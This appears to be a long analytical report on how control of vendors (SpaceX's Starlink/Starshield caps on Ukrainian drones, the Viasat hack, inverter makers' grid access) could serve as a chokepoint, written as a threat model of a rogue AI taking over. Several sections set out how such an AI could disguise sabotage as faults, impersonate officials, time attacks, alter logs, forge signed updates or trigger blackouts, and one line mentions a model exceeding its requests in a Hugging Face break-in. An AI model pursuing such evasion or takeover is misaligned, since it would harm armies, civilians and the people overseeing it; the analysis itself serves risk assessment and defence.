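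Starlink's published terms support Musk's account of the contract. Under them, the service is not designed or intended for use in offensive or defensive weapons, which is stricter than his summary, since he said defensive use was allowed. But enforcing those terms would not explain what Ukrainian crews experienced. Beskrestnov replied that civilian Starlink already cut out on drones flying faster than 70 to 90 km/h in Ukraine and did not work in Russia at all, so the army could not have used it for medium-range or deep strikes. A change to the civilian service also should not have capped the military one.

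The competing accounts may be compatible. Somebody in the White House could have asked for a slowdown, and Musk could have agreed and given the instruction at SpaceX. Both sets of anonymous sources would then be right about the part they saw. Musk could also have acted on his own initiative after learning that Trump would not object.

The October cap was very probably deliberate. It appeared overnight, the threshold was a round number in American units, and Musk acknowledged tightening at least the civilian service. It is much less clear who asked for it, because most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to protect their own side. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the department or its contractors had contributed.

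### The limits return in November

Full speed lasted about two weeks. Lee heard about the 160 km/h limit from a Ukrainian unit on 9 November. On 12 November Zelensky said publicly that Starshield had been running with systematic speed limits for several days along the entire front and in occupied territory. Ravid (2026) pointed out in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* that Trump's envoys were meeting Vladimir Putin around the same time. Senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that they saw the cap as pressure during the peace talks.

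SpaceX now denied that anything had happened. "This is false," a company official told Altman. "There has been no change." *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026) reports that the US government had still not commented a day later and that Zelensky said Ukraine had no clear explanations.

Katola reports that one Ukrainian official said 100% of Starshield missions were failing by the third day. That is hard to reconcile with a cap that leaves slower drones connected, and with Lee's view at about the same time that it was too early to judge the effect on the battlefield. The official may have meant only missions that needed the higher speeds. For those, a failure rate near 100% is plausible, because the pilot loses the link whenever the drone flies that fast.

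The limits were apparently still in force in early December. Zelensky told Bloomberg on 24 November that SpaceX was still restricting terminals over occupied territory, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026). On 2 December, Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine’s Starshield?* (2026) described the cap there as continuing. By then Kyiv was saying that SpaceX had cited a technical issue, and Musk was saying that he had restricted only Starlink.

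A senior NATO official told the Ukrainian broadcaster Hromadske that the situation was "ambiguous and confusing". SpaceX's two services had lost different capabilities at different times and in different regions, so NATO, too, did not know the full extent of the restrictions or who was deciding on them.

Press reports disagree about what each service is used for. Ravid writes that Ukraine runs its defensive drones on Starlink and keeps Starshield for offensive operations, while Cook writes that the Starshield limits make it harder to intercept Russian drones. An army that loses a link may not immediately know which of the vendor's services has failed, or why.

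### An order in 2022 and two outages in 2025

Some Ukrainian forces had also lost Starlink in late September 2022, while advancing in the Kherson region. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, reportedly because he feared that Ukrainian gains would provoke a Russian nuclear response. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Reconnaissance drones lost their connection, artillery units had trouble aiming, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

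The alleged order went further than Musk's refusal to activate Starlink near Crimea, because it cut off a service that troops were already using in an attack. The Financial Times reported outages among advancing Ukrainian troops soon afterwards, in October 2022, but the order stayed hidden for much longer than the caps of 2026 did.

The outage of 24 July 2025 was probably an ordinary accident. Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours, and Brovdi, the drone commander, said it was down along the entire front. SpaceX blamed a failure in the internal software that runs its core network. Civilian customers on several continents also lost their connections, so few people had reason to think somebody was targeting Ukraine. Another Starlink outage, in August, left US Navy drone boats adrift. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, so being favoured by the vendor evidently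 doesn't protect a customer from network faults.

For a drone pilot, the order in 2022 and the fault in 2025 would have looked much the same at first, because in both cases the video stopped and the controls no longer worked. Telling them apart required the pattern across many users, which took time to assemble, and information from inside the company, which in the Kherson case took years to come out.

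### What a hostile AI could hide behind

If a rogue AI had taken over part of SpaceX and set the same 160 km/h cap, Ukraine's terminals would have behaved the same way. Kyiv would probably have suspected Musk or Trump, as it did in reality, because both had obvious motives and an AI did not come to mind. Both could have truthfully denied it and still convinced few people, because everyone was used to denials by then. This is an inference, and nothing suggests that an AI had any part in the actual caps.

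The AI might not need to break into the vendor. According to Reuters' sources, the October slowdown began with a message to leaders at the Defense Department. An AI that could convincingly imitate a senior official might send a similar message and have people who believed it was genuine slow the drones. Whether that would work depends on how the Pentagon and SpaceX verify instructions, and neither has published its procedures. The political circumstances would help the deception, since in October an order to slow Ukraine's drones would have surprised almost nobody who had followed the refinery dispute.

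The regularity of the cap made the disruption easier to identify as deliberate. Zelensky said the military had investigated and found systematic limits, not random errors. A rogue AI could try to hide that a disruption was deliberate by imitating a fault, for example by dropping links at irregular intervals and restoring them before anyone finished investigating. This would be less effective, since a commander can plan around occasional dropouts more easily than around a complete loss of service.

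A worldwide outage avoids that tradeoff, at least for a few hours. It does the most damage and can also pass for an accident, because engineers who remembered the July 2025 outage would probably assume at first that it was one. If the AI needed only two or three hours, SpaceX might still be looking for a software bug by the time the AI had finished.

However, an AI may find it harder to hide than the confusion of 2026 suggests. Much of that confusion seems to have come from people who knew what had happened and would not say so. SpaceX can presumably see in its own systems when somebody changes a speed limit and on whose authority, so a company that wanted to find an intruder would have a large advantage over an ally guessing from outside. This advantage would shrink if the AI could alter the logs, and it would do little for Ukraine if the company kept its findings to itself.

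### How Ukraine got its service back in October

Ukraine noticed the disruption even though it was a secret who had acted. Troops lost their links overnight, and the exact threshold was public the same day. Within two days, Ukrainian officials had contacted the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and Reuters was reporting on the alleged order. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly reminded Musk that his European customers were watching. The nine senators wrote their letter, and both Republicans and Democrats called for investigations.

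The cap lasted ten days. The defence ministry credited direct dialogue and Zelensky's firm stance for its removal. Zelensky thanked Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump, and later said that public attention had helped. These explanations are plausible, though Kyiv had an interest in flattering people it might need again. Washington may also have had its own reasons for wanting the dispute to end, since it had begun a new diplomatic push and Russia had agreed on 21 October to resume three-way talks.

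Fast detection is a problem for the chokepoint reading. An AI that degraded an army's links would probably have hours, not months, before soldiers noticed. It could not count on the vendor's staff ignoring the soldiers' complaints, particularly if the company did not want the service slowed. Engineers who found an unauthorised cap could try to remove it the same day.

But the pressure in October worked on Musk, who had customers and government contracts to protect, and on Trump, who faced an election. A rogue AI would have no such concerns, so complaints could help only by persuading people to take back control of the system, if they still could.

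The same pressure did not produce a quick result in November. The European Commission called the reported limits unacceptable if confirmed, and Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said her government would raise the matter with Washington. Two of the senators called the restrictions outrageous. Three weeks later the limits were apparently still in place. Ten days may therefore be closer to a good outcome than a typical one, even when the people in charge of the vendor are known and can be reached.

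The restrictions were also only speed limits. Musk wrote in October that the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately if Starlink were turned off, and added that this was not a threat. He may be exaggerating his company's importance, and nobody has tested the claim. But an AI that controlled the network would have no obvious reason to stop at slowing drones. A total cutoff would also disrupt the communications and command links that the caps had left working.

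### The search for substitutes

Cook writes that Ukraine has no real alternative to SpaceX for now. Some drones can already switch to another link in flight, however. Georgy Trishkin, a spaceflight commentator, told The Insider that drones using Starlink lost it near the Russian border and switched to other methods, including Russian mobile networks, using Russian SIM cards. The mobile link works only where there is coverage, and it depends on Russian phone companies, which can also cut service.

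Ukraine is also developing its own satellite communications. It has put a first satellite into orbit and plans a network of about a hundred, but Ukrainian officials acknowledge it will not come close to replacing SpaceX's system, according to Altman. Starlink has thousands of satellites. A small network might still carry the most important traffic, such as orders between headquarters, if the army reserved it for emergencies. It would be much less useful for hundreds of drones sending live video at once.

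Other European countries depend on American satellites more broadly, for reconnaissance, targeting and early warning as well as communications, and their own satellite projects are slow and expensive. Frederiksen said that Ukraine and other European countries could not protect their citizens without access to these satellites. James Westlake of Molfar, a Ukrainian intelligence firm, told Cook that access now depended on the whims of a very small number of people.

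Each cap also gives Ukraine another reason to build drones that can find and hit a target without a pilot, because these drones don't need a substitute network for the last part of their flight.

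## Attackers take over Viasat's management system, February 2022

The people who restricted Starlink and Starshield either ran SpaceX or could give it orders, but Viasat, another American satellite company, lost control of its equipment to outsiders. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers got into the system that managed part of Viasat's KA-SAT network and used it to knock tens of thousands of customers' modems offline. US and EU officials said the aim was to degrade communications for Ukraine's government and military, according to The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions*. The US, Britain and the EU publicly blamed Russia that May.

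This is the closest known case to the chokepoint reading. Attackers with no right to command the modems gained the vendor's power to do so and used it against an army on the first morning of an invasion, though the army may not have lost much.

### What happened to the modems

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband, mostly to homes and businesses in Europe. Viasat owned it, but a subsidiary of the operator Eutelsat still ran its ground systems.

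Just after 5 a.m. Ukrainian time, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. The attackers also used the management system to send commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to get online. The largest wave of disconnections began at 6:15 and lasted about 45 minutes, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

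The modems carried out the management commands because they were genuine and came through the proper channel. Viasat found no sign that the attackers had altered its modem software or used its update process. Keeping the signing keys offline would not have helped, because an ordinary management command could disable a modem.

The attackers, however, hit only one section of the network, which served consumers. Several thousand customers in Ukraine lost service, as did tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Most of the previously active modems in Ukraine failed. But the government and mobile customers that Viasat managed directly stayed online, as did most of KA-SAT's other users. (The Record puts the total at more than 100,000 customers.) Ukrainian troops who lost their connection had presumably been using the consumer service.

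The damage also spread to countries that were not at war. DFRLab's *A Parallel Terrain* (2023) points out that states and armies do not dominate the infrastructure that carries wartime information. An attack on an army's connection can therefore easily hit civilians. In Germany, about 6,000 wind turbines kept running but lost their remote connection, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. The Record's statement that the attack made 5,800 turbines malfunction is somewhat misleading.

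Engineers stabilised the network largely within hours and completely within several days. Restoring the modems took much longer. Their hardware was intact and a factory reset would have fixed them, but Viasat could not repair every modem remotely and decided it was more efficient to send new ones. By 30 March, almost five weeks after the attack, it had shipped nearly 30,000 to distributors, or about 900 a day, and was still sending more. According to a Reuters report cited in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, someone was still trying to interfere with the service, but Viasat was blocking the attempts.

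The fourth premise of the chokepoint reading was that humans cannot quickly regain control of the vendor's system. Viasat's engineers did regain control quickly, but many customers were apparently still waiting for a working modem weeks later. The argument therefore doesn't need so strong a premise. A rogue AI that sent a destructive command would need control of the vendor only until the command reached the equipment. But it would probably get only one attempt, and it would have nothing left to bargain with, whereas an AI that merely suspended a service could offer to restore it.

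Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from Viasat. Aerospace America lists two other main sources, a study from Johns Hopkins University and a security researcher's examination of one of the modems. All three agree on how the attackers got in. Viasat had an interest in showing that its government customers were safe, so that part of its account deserves some caution.

### How much Ukraine's army lost

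In early March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior official at Ukraine's communications security agency, told reporters that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Journalists took him to mean military communications, and the quote spread widely. That reading also matched what experts expected. Pablo Breuer, a former technologist for US special operations command, told Reuters that land-based radios have limited range and that forces using modern weapons must rely on satellites.

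Zhora later told Zetter Zero Day that satellites were only a backup for the army and that its main links were land lines, which kept working, so commanders could still coordinate their forces. This is compatible with his earlier remark about a huge loss in communications, because a recording of the press conference shows that he never specified whose communications he meant.

Some readers did not believe him, because land lines do not reach soldiers at the front. They argued that once Russia jammed the radios, those soldiers would have had only satellites or insecure mobile phones. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military said that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, that mobile networks never went down, and that the military had been introducing secure messaging apps. *Left in the dark* gives Viasat more importance and says Ukraine relied on its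 network until Starlink terminals arrived.

Other attacks make the hack's effect harder to isolate. The commander of a Ukrainian tank brigade told the Washington Post that military communications were "completely paralyzed" at times, but the newspaper attributed this to Russian jamming and did not mention the hack.

Zhora is probably right about the army as a whole, because Ukrainian forces kept coordinating well enough to stop the advance on Kyiv. But he had reason to play down the damage, and in March he had refused to give details. Individual units that depended on a satellite link may have suffered much more. There seems to be no public figure for how many military terminals failed.

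The attack is therefore much better evidence that an outsider can gain a vendor's authority, the first premise of the chokepoint reading, than that doing so paralyses an army. Ukraine's army had other ways to communicate in 2022. By 2026 it was using SpaceX's network to fly interceptors and strike drones, so a similar attack on SpaceX would very likely do more harm than the Viasat attack did.

### Three larger failures

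A vendor's software updates can reach far more machines than one satellite network does. In 2017 attackers hijacked the updates of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, to release NotPetya, malware that destroyed data and spread by itself between computers. The US and Britain blamed Russia's military. In 2020 spies hid code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. The US government later identified them as Russian. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update.

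| | Reach | Speed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Viasat, 2022** | Tens of thousands of modems | About 45 minutes for the largest wave | Days for the network, more than a month for the modems |
| **NotPetya, 2017** | Organisations in about 65 countries, with some $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate | Hours | Ten days for the shipping company Maersk to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs |
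| **SolarWinds, 2020** | Up to 18,000 customers received the update, and the spies broke into about 100 companies and nine US agencies | About nine months before anyone discovered it | Up to 18 months, by a US official's estimate |
| **CrowdStrike, 2024** | About 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate | 78 minutes until the company withdrew the update | About a week for 97% of its Windows customers' machines |

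The CrowdStrike accident best shows how much a single bad update can stop, and how fast. It hit less than 1% of the world's Windows computers but still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but by then many computers had crashed and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. As with Viasat, the damage lasted far longer than the mistake. Repairing weapons could take even longer, since a technician might have to reach a ship or a trench.

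Russia and China largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage because few organisations there used its software. This suggests a limit to how far a single vendor can serve as a chokepoint. Rival armies tend to buy from different vendors, so an AI that seized one American company might disable America's allies and leave China's forces untouched. To defeat humanity as a whole, it would need to seize several such companies in several countries.

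NotPetya was much less selective than the Viasat attack. It spread from a Ukrainian tax program to Maersk in Denmark, the drug company Merck in the US and Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. A rogue AI that ran in commercial data centres and needed the electricity grid could hurt itself in the same way, so it would have reason to avoid weapons that spread on their own.

The SolarWinds attack shows why a valid signature does not prove that an update is safe. The spies inserted their code before the company signed the update, so customers' computers accepted it. They then used their access against only a small share of the customers who had installed it. Ukrainian troops noticed the Starshield cap overnight because their drones stopped working properly, but most SolarWinds customers had nothing to notice. If a rogue AI gained access to a vendor, it might also do best to wait until a conflict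 began before acting.

These were mostly office computers and servers, and weapons may be better isolated. A drone that takes orders over a commercial network cannot be completely cut off from it, but the drone does not have to run the same software as an airline's check-in computers.

### What AI changes

Skilled people carried out the attacks on Viasat, M.E.Doc and SolarWinds. A rogue AI would need comparable ability to do the same, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether AI systems have it.

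*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure exploit writing. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

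The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, so some of the rise may only reflect more searching. The maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited programs, tried the model and got one minor flaw and four false alarms.

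Tests on simulated networks are closer to what happened at Viasat, because the model has to work through several machines and complete a whole attack alone. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two such networks. Mythos Preview completed one, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports "significant improvement" on such simulations. A simulation may well be easier to attack than a real vendor with its own security staff, so this result doesn't show that the model could take over a satellite company. But an AI could try many vendors and would need to succeed only once or twice. These results date from the first half of 2026, so they probably understate what the best models can do in December.

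Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Armies may struggle to keep up because they have to test an update before trusting it on a weapon. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell computer security, but the warning is broadly consistent with the test results.

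An AI able to attack a vendor would not necessarily do so, but the July break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that models can go beyond what people have asked of them. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Could an AI forge a signed update?

An AI that could forge a vendor's signature might not have to break into the vendor. The vendor can quickly compute its public key from its secret key, but the signature is secure only if it is extremely hard to compute the secret key from the public key, which every device contains. An AI with a fast enough method for doing that could sign its own software, and the equipment would accept it as the vendor's.

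Humans could then hold the vendor's offices, machines and secret key without controlling what its equipment accepted. But the AI would still have to find a way to deliver the forged update to the weapon. The update also wouldn't give it control over a whitelist, because the list is on the vendor's servers, not in the weapon.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using the AI model Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Against a weaker version of HAWK, the attack recovers secret keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice within a few hours, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The attack affected no systems in use.

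On 2 December the US National Security Agency and two other government bodies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (NSA press release). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

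They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The statement therefore does not show that anybody can forge an update signature, or make clear whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. It is also easy to confuse with a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards that Anthropic published on 30 November. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said that attack was not practical.

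Experts have tried to work out the rest from hints. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, looks at which algorithms the agency singled out and infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that a source Schneier considered reliable told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from its list is not necessarily insecure.

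If Valsorda is right, update signatures could be at risk, because many of them use these curves. But cryptographers call a scheme broken once someone finds a method meaningfully faster than the best one known, even if that method is still too slow to use. Finding the secret key for a 256-bit curve should take around 2^128 steps. A method a million times faster would be a major result, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about ten million years to find the key. The public does not know whether the new weaknesses are of this kind or far more serious.

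Weapons already in service would be among the hardest things to fix. Many devices check new software against a key and an algorithm that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The National Security Agency warned that these may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase and told owners to plan to replace fielded equipment where necessary (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), but that doesn't help secure a missile bought in 2020. If a device can switch to a new algorithm, the vendor has to send the update before an attacker learns to forge signatures made with the old one.

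Forgery could also help humans. A government that knew how to forge the vendor's signature could sign an update that disabled captured weapons, even if the AI had stolen or destroyed the vendor's key. The government would have to act before the AI changed which updates the weapons accept.

But the AI might well have the method first. People found the December weaknesses while testing AI models, so withholding the details may stop human attackers but not a model that can rediscover them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are increasing safeguards on both internal and commercial models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

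## Solar inverters and a manufacturer's reach into the power grid

Armies also depend on infrastructure they do not own, including the electricity grid. In Europe, several makers of solar inverters can reach so much generating capacity over the internet that switching it off all at once could disturb the grid. A rogue AI that took over one of these companies might be able to cause a blackout without using a weapon.

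### What an inverter does and who can reach it

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current the grid uses. The inverter also regulates how much power the panels deliver. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, calls it the "brain" of a solar, wind or battery installation. Batteries, heat pumps and car chargers contain inverters too.

Inverter makers keep remote access mostly for convenience, because it lets them diagnose faults, close security holes and add features without sending a technician. In a typical home system, the inverter sends its data to the maker's cloud service, which the owner and installer log in to through an app. The maker therefore decides how much access everyone else gets. Some makers limit the warranty on inverters that are not online.

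These details come from *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for SolarPower Europe, the European solar industry's association. DNV assumed that 70% of home and small commercial systems were online, but thought the true share was above 90%. Large solar farms are usually better protected because their operators block the manufacturer's access once the plant is running, although they still install its software updates. But in 2024, about 65% of Europe's 337 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity was on roofs. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

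A grid has to match generation to consumption at every moment. If generation suddenly falls short, the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 hertz, and operators make up the difference from a reserve. If the loss is too large for the reserve, the frequency keeps falling until automatic systems disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. Inverters can make a severe disturbance worse, because European standards require them to disconnect when the frequency falls below 47.5 hertz or the voltage stays too high or too low.

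Rooftop systems disconnected in this way during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. No manufacturer had told them to disconnect. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, explains that the control systems of many electronic devices reacted to one another and amplified the oscillations, which can happen even when every device works properly. Someone who controlled a large fleet of inverters could try to start such a chain reaction on purpose.

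### Deye's inverters lock up, November 2024

In mid-November 2024, some American homes lost their solar power when inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working. A message on the screen told owners to contact their dealer. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, an article on a German technology blog, dates the shutdown to 15 November and shows a message that listed Britain and Pakistan as well as the US. Owners also reported dead inverters in Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that only "a few inverters" had displayed the message, all in the US. The owners' reports contradict Deye's claim about location, but they don't reliably show how many inverters were affected.

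This probably arose from a commercial dispute. Deye manufactures inverters for the American company Sol-Ark, which reportedly had exclusive rights to sell them in the US. Other dealers had been selling Deye's own brand there. Deye cited safety, because the inverters lacked American certification. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, pointed out that the messages on the inverters' screens referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark said it had no control over what Deye did and offered affected households discounted replacements.

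Deye denied sending any remote command. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and display the warning automatically if the check fails. Such a check resembles the expiring licences that would stop equipment unless the vendor renewed them. Deye's account doesn't explain why so many owners had trouble at about the same time. BornCity reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that the check relied on information from Deye.

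Very little is known about how service came back. A commenter on BornCity wrote that Deye supplied an unlock code for a house in Costa Rica after 16 days without power or running water, and that the inverter then needed new software. One comment is weak evidence, but if Deye did handle each case individually, restoring a million inverters would take far longer than locking them.

Deye has also stopped inverters with an update. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, some German owners of small balcony systems complained that their inverters stopped supplying power after an automatic update. The problem seems to have affected mainly systems without an external safety relay. The update reached inverters even when owners had blocked one of the internet addresses involved, so customers who try to block the manufacturer's access may find it harder than they expect.

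### How many gigawatts would matter

The Deye lockout was far too small to threaten a grid. To find out how large a disruption would have to be, DNV worked out who could get access to inverters and what they could do with it. It then simulated sudden changes in solar output, using models of the European grid from the association of grid operators.

DNV used two thresholds. The first, 3 GW, is the reserve that the European grid needs to hold. The second, 10 GW, is the loss that DNV estimated would most likely set off cascading outages. DNV cautioned that a more precise figure would need more research and would probably vary across the grid. It withheld the detailed simulation results as sensitive, so outsiders cannot check them.

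Nobody publishes how much capacity each maker can reach, so DNV started from shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023. Huawei shipped 114 GW, Sungrow 54 GW, SMA 30 GW and SolarEdge 25 GW. Assuming that each maker could reach 70% of what it had shipped, DNV counted seven companies with more than 10 GW and 13 with more than 5 GW. (The published shipment figures actually give six and twelve, which hardly changes the picture.)

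European politicians worry mostly about the Chinese companies, including Huawei and Sungrow. A manufacturer's nationality would matter less to a rogue AI than its security, so the German company SMA and the Israeli company SolarEdge could also be targets. The AI might not even need to go through a manufacturer. Solarman, a cloud platform for managing solar systems, has access to roughly 200 GW, and researchers at the security company Bitdefender found flaws that let them take over any account on it.

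DNV also scored each kind of attack from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood, then multiplied the three numbers. Hacking a maker's access scored 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. An attack with the maker's cooperation scored 5 × 5 × 1 = 25, because it would be devastating and easy but very unlikely. DNV gives the lowest likelihood score to unprecedented events that could count as a declaration of war. A rogue AI in control of the maker might not fear war as a government does. Raising the likelihood from 1 to 2 would double the score to 50, well into the range DNV calls critical. The scale is crude, but the lower score for an attack with the maker's cooperation depends heavily on deterrence between states.

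### One maker at noon and at night

Suppose an AI takes over a manufacturer that has shipped 17 GW of inverters to Europe, as GoodWe and Fronius each have. Under DNV's assumption, the AI could reach about 12 GW of that capacity. That is four times the reserve, but 12 GW is the inverters' maximum output, and they usually deliver much less. The table uses illustrative percentages and leaves out batteries.

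| Share of full output | Loss if the maker can reach 12 GW | Loss if the maker can reach 80 GW, like Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, on a sunny midday | 7 GW | 48 GW |
| 10%, on a dull winter day | 1.2 GW | 8 GW |
| 0%, at night | 0 | 0 |

At midday the smaller maker could cut off more than twice as much power as the reserve can replace. Some customers might lose power, but the loss would still be below DNV's estimate for a cascade. In winter the grid could probably absorb the loss. When two French nuclear reactors tripped together in 2023, the grid lost 2.66 GW, but the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which automatic disconnections begin. With Huawei's reach, an AI could cut off several times DNV's cascade estimate on a sunny day and nearly reach it on a dull one.

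Not all of this capacity is on the same grid. The shared Continental network runs from Portugal to Estonia, according to the EU energy regulators' agency ACER (2026), but its list of members does not include Britain or Ireland. The figures for shipments to Europe include both, so the loss on any one grid would be smaller than the table shows. Some inverters shipped since 2015 will also have broken or been retired.

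DNV rated a sudden loss as worse than a gradual one of the same size, because operators can compensate for a slow decline. Commands sent one after another might give operators time to respond, but an update containing a timer would let every inverter act at the same moment.

Suddenly changing the inverters' reactive power might do more damage than switching them off. Inverters can use reactive power to push the local voltage up or down, and DNV was particularly concerned about sudden changes in its simulations. If a large fleet abruptly went from raising the voltage to lowering it, or the reverse, protective equipment might disconnect much bigger power stations nearby. DNV could not say how well the grid's voltage controls would cope. Comparing the gigawatts lost with the reserve could therefore underestimate an attack that used the inverters' other functions.

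### Undocumented radios

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese inverters and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. One source said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Utilities often use firewalls to stop inverters from contacting their makers in China, but a hidden radio could bypass the firewall.

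Both sources were anonymous. They named no manufacturers and would not say how many devices the experts had found, according to the Reuters text republished by The Watch, a journal for military and security professionals. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. The Energy Department said only that makers did not always document what their products could do, and that undocumented functions "may not have malicious intent". The trade publication pv magazine could not verify the claims, it reported in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025). Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo". A Huawei spokesman in Austria ruled out back doors in the company's inverters, according to stol.it's *USA fanden verdächtige Funkmodule in China-Wechselrichtern*.

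An innocent explanation is quite possible. DNV has looked for back doors in inverters and found no direct evidence of intentional ones. It says makers commonly add a cellular connection to industrial equipment for reliability or support, and often document it poorly. DW knew of no case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

The dispute over hidden radios matters less for home systems than the headlines suggested, because an AI that controlled the manufacturer's cloud service could usually reach a rooftop inverter through the inverter's normal internet connection. A hidden radio would matter more at a large plant whose operator believed it had blocked the manufacturer's access.

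### Limits on remote access

On 12 November 2024, three days before the Deye lockout, Lithuania's parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to keep Chinese companies out of the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts, according to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024). The country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size. New plants had to comply from May 2025 and existing ones by May 2026.

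Chinese makers can still sell inverters in Lithuania and maintain them through a third party, as pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains. This removes the maker's direct control but gives some control to the third party, which could still install a malicious update if it failed to recognise it. Most home systems are also far below the 100-kilowatt limit, so the rule doesn't cover them.

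The EU has moved more slowly. In April 2026 the European Commission adopted interim guidance that denies EU funding to solar and battery projects using inverters from high-risk countries, including China (S&P Global, *Cybersecurity and clean energy*, 2026). In September it refused to delay the phase-out (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026). A draft that month would have targeted individual suppliers instead of whole countries (*EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers*, 2026). In October an expert group advising the Commission recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers*, 2026). In late November the EU was still discussing what to restrict (*Chinesische Wechselrichter und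 Batteriezellen*, 2026).

The US went further in July 2026, when its communications regulator stopped authorising new models of internet-connected inverters made abroad, the law firm Steptoe reports. PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks* reports that China has not allowed remote control of devices in its own power grid since 2019. If China enforces that rule, an AI that took control of a Chinese inverter maker might be able to do more harm in Europe than in China.

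Funding rules and bans on new models do nothing about inverters already on roofs. Restrictions on suppliers also only partly address the risk from a rogue AI, which could break into an approved European maker. DNV's proposals for better security at every company with large-scale remote access would help with both problems.

### What an army would lose

A blackout would probably take much longer to hinder an army than a satellite cutoff would. Bases and headquarters have generators, troops in the field run their equipment from vehicles and batteries, and governments can reconnect important sites first. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power stations and substations since 2022 without stopping Ukraine's army from fighting. Those attacks destroyed equipment that takes months to replace, whereas a grid that shut down automatically to prevent damage can often restart within a day or two.

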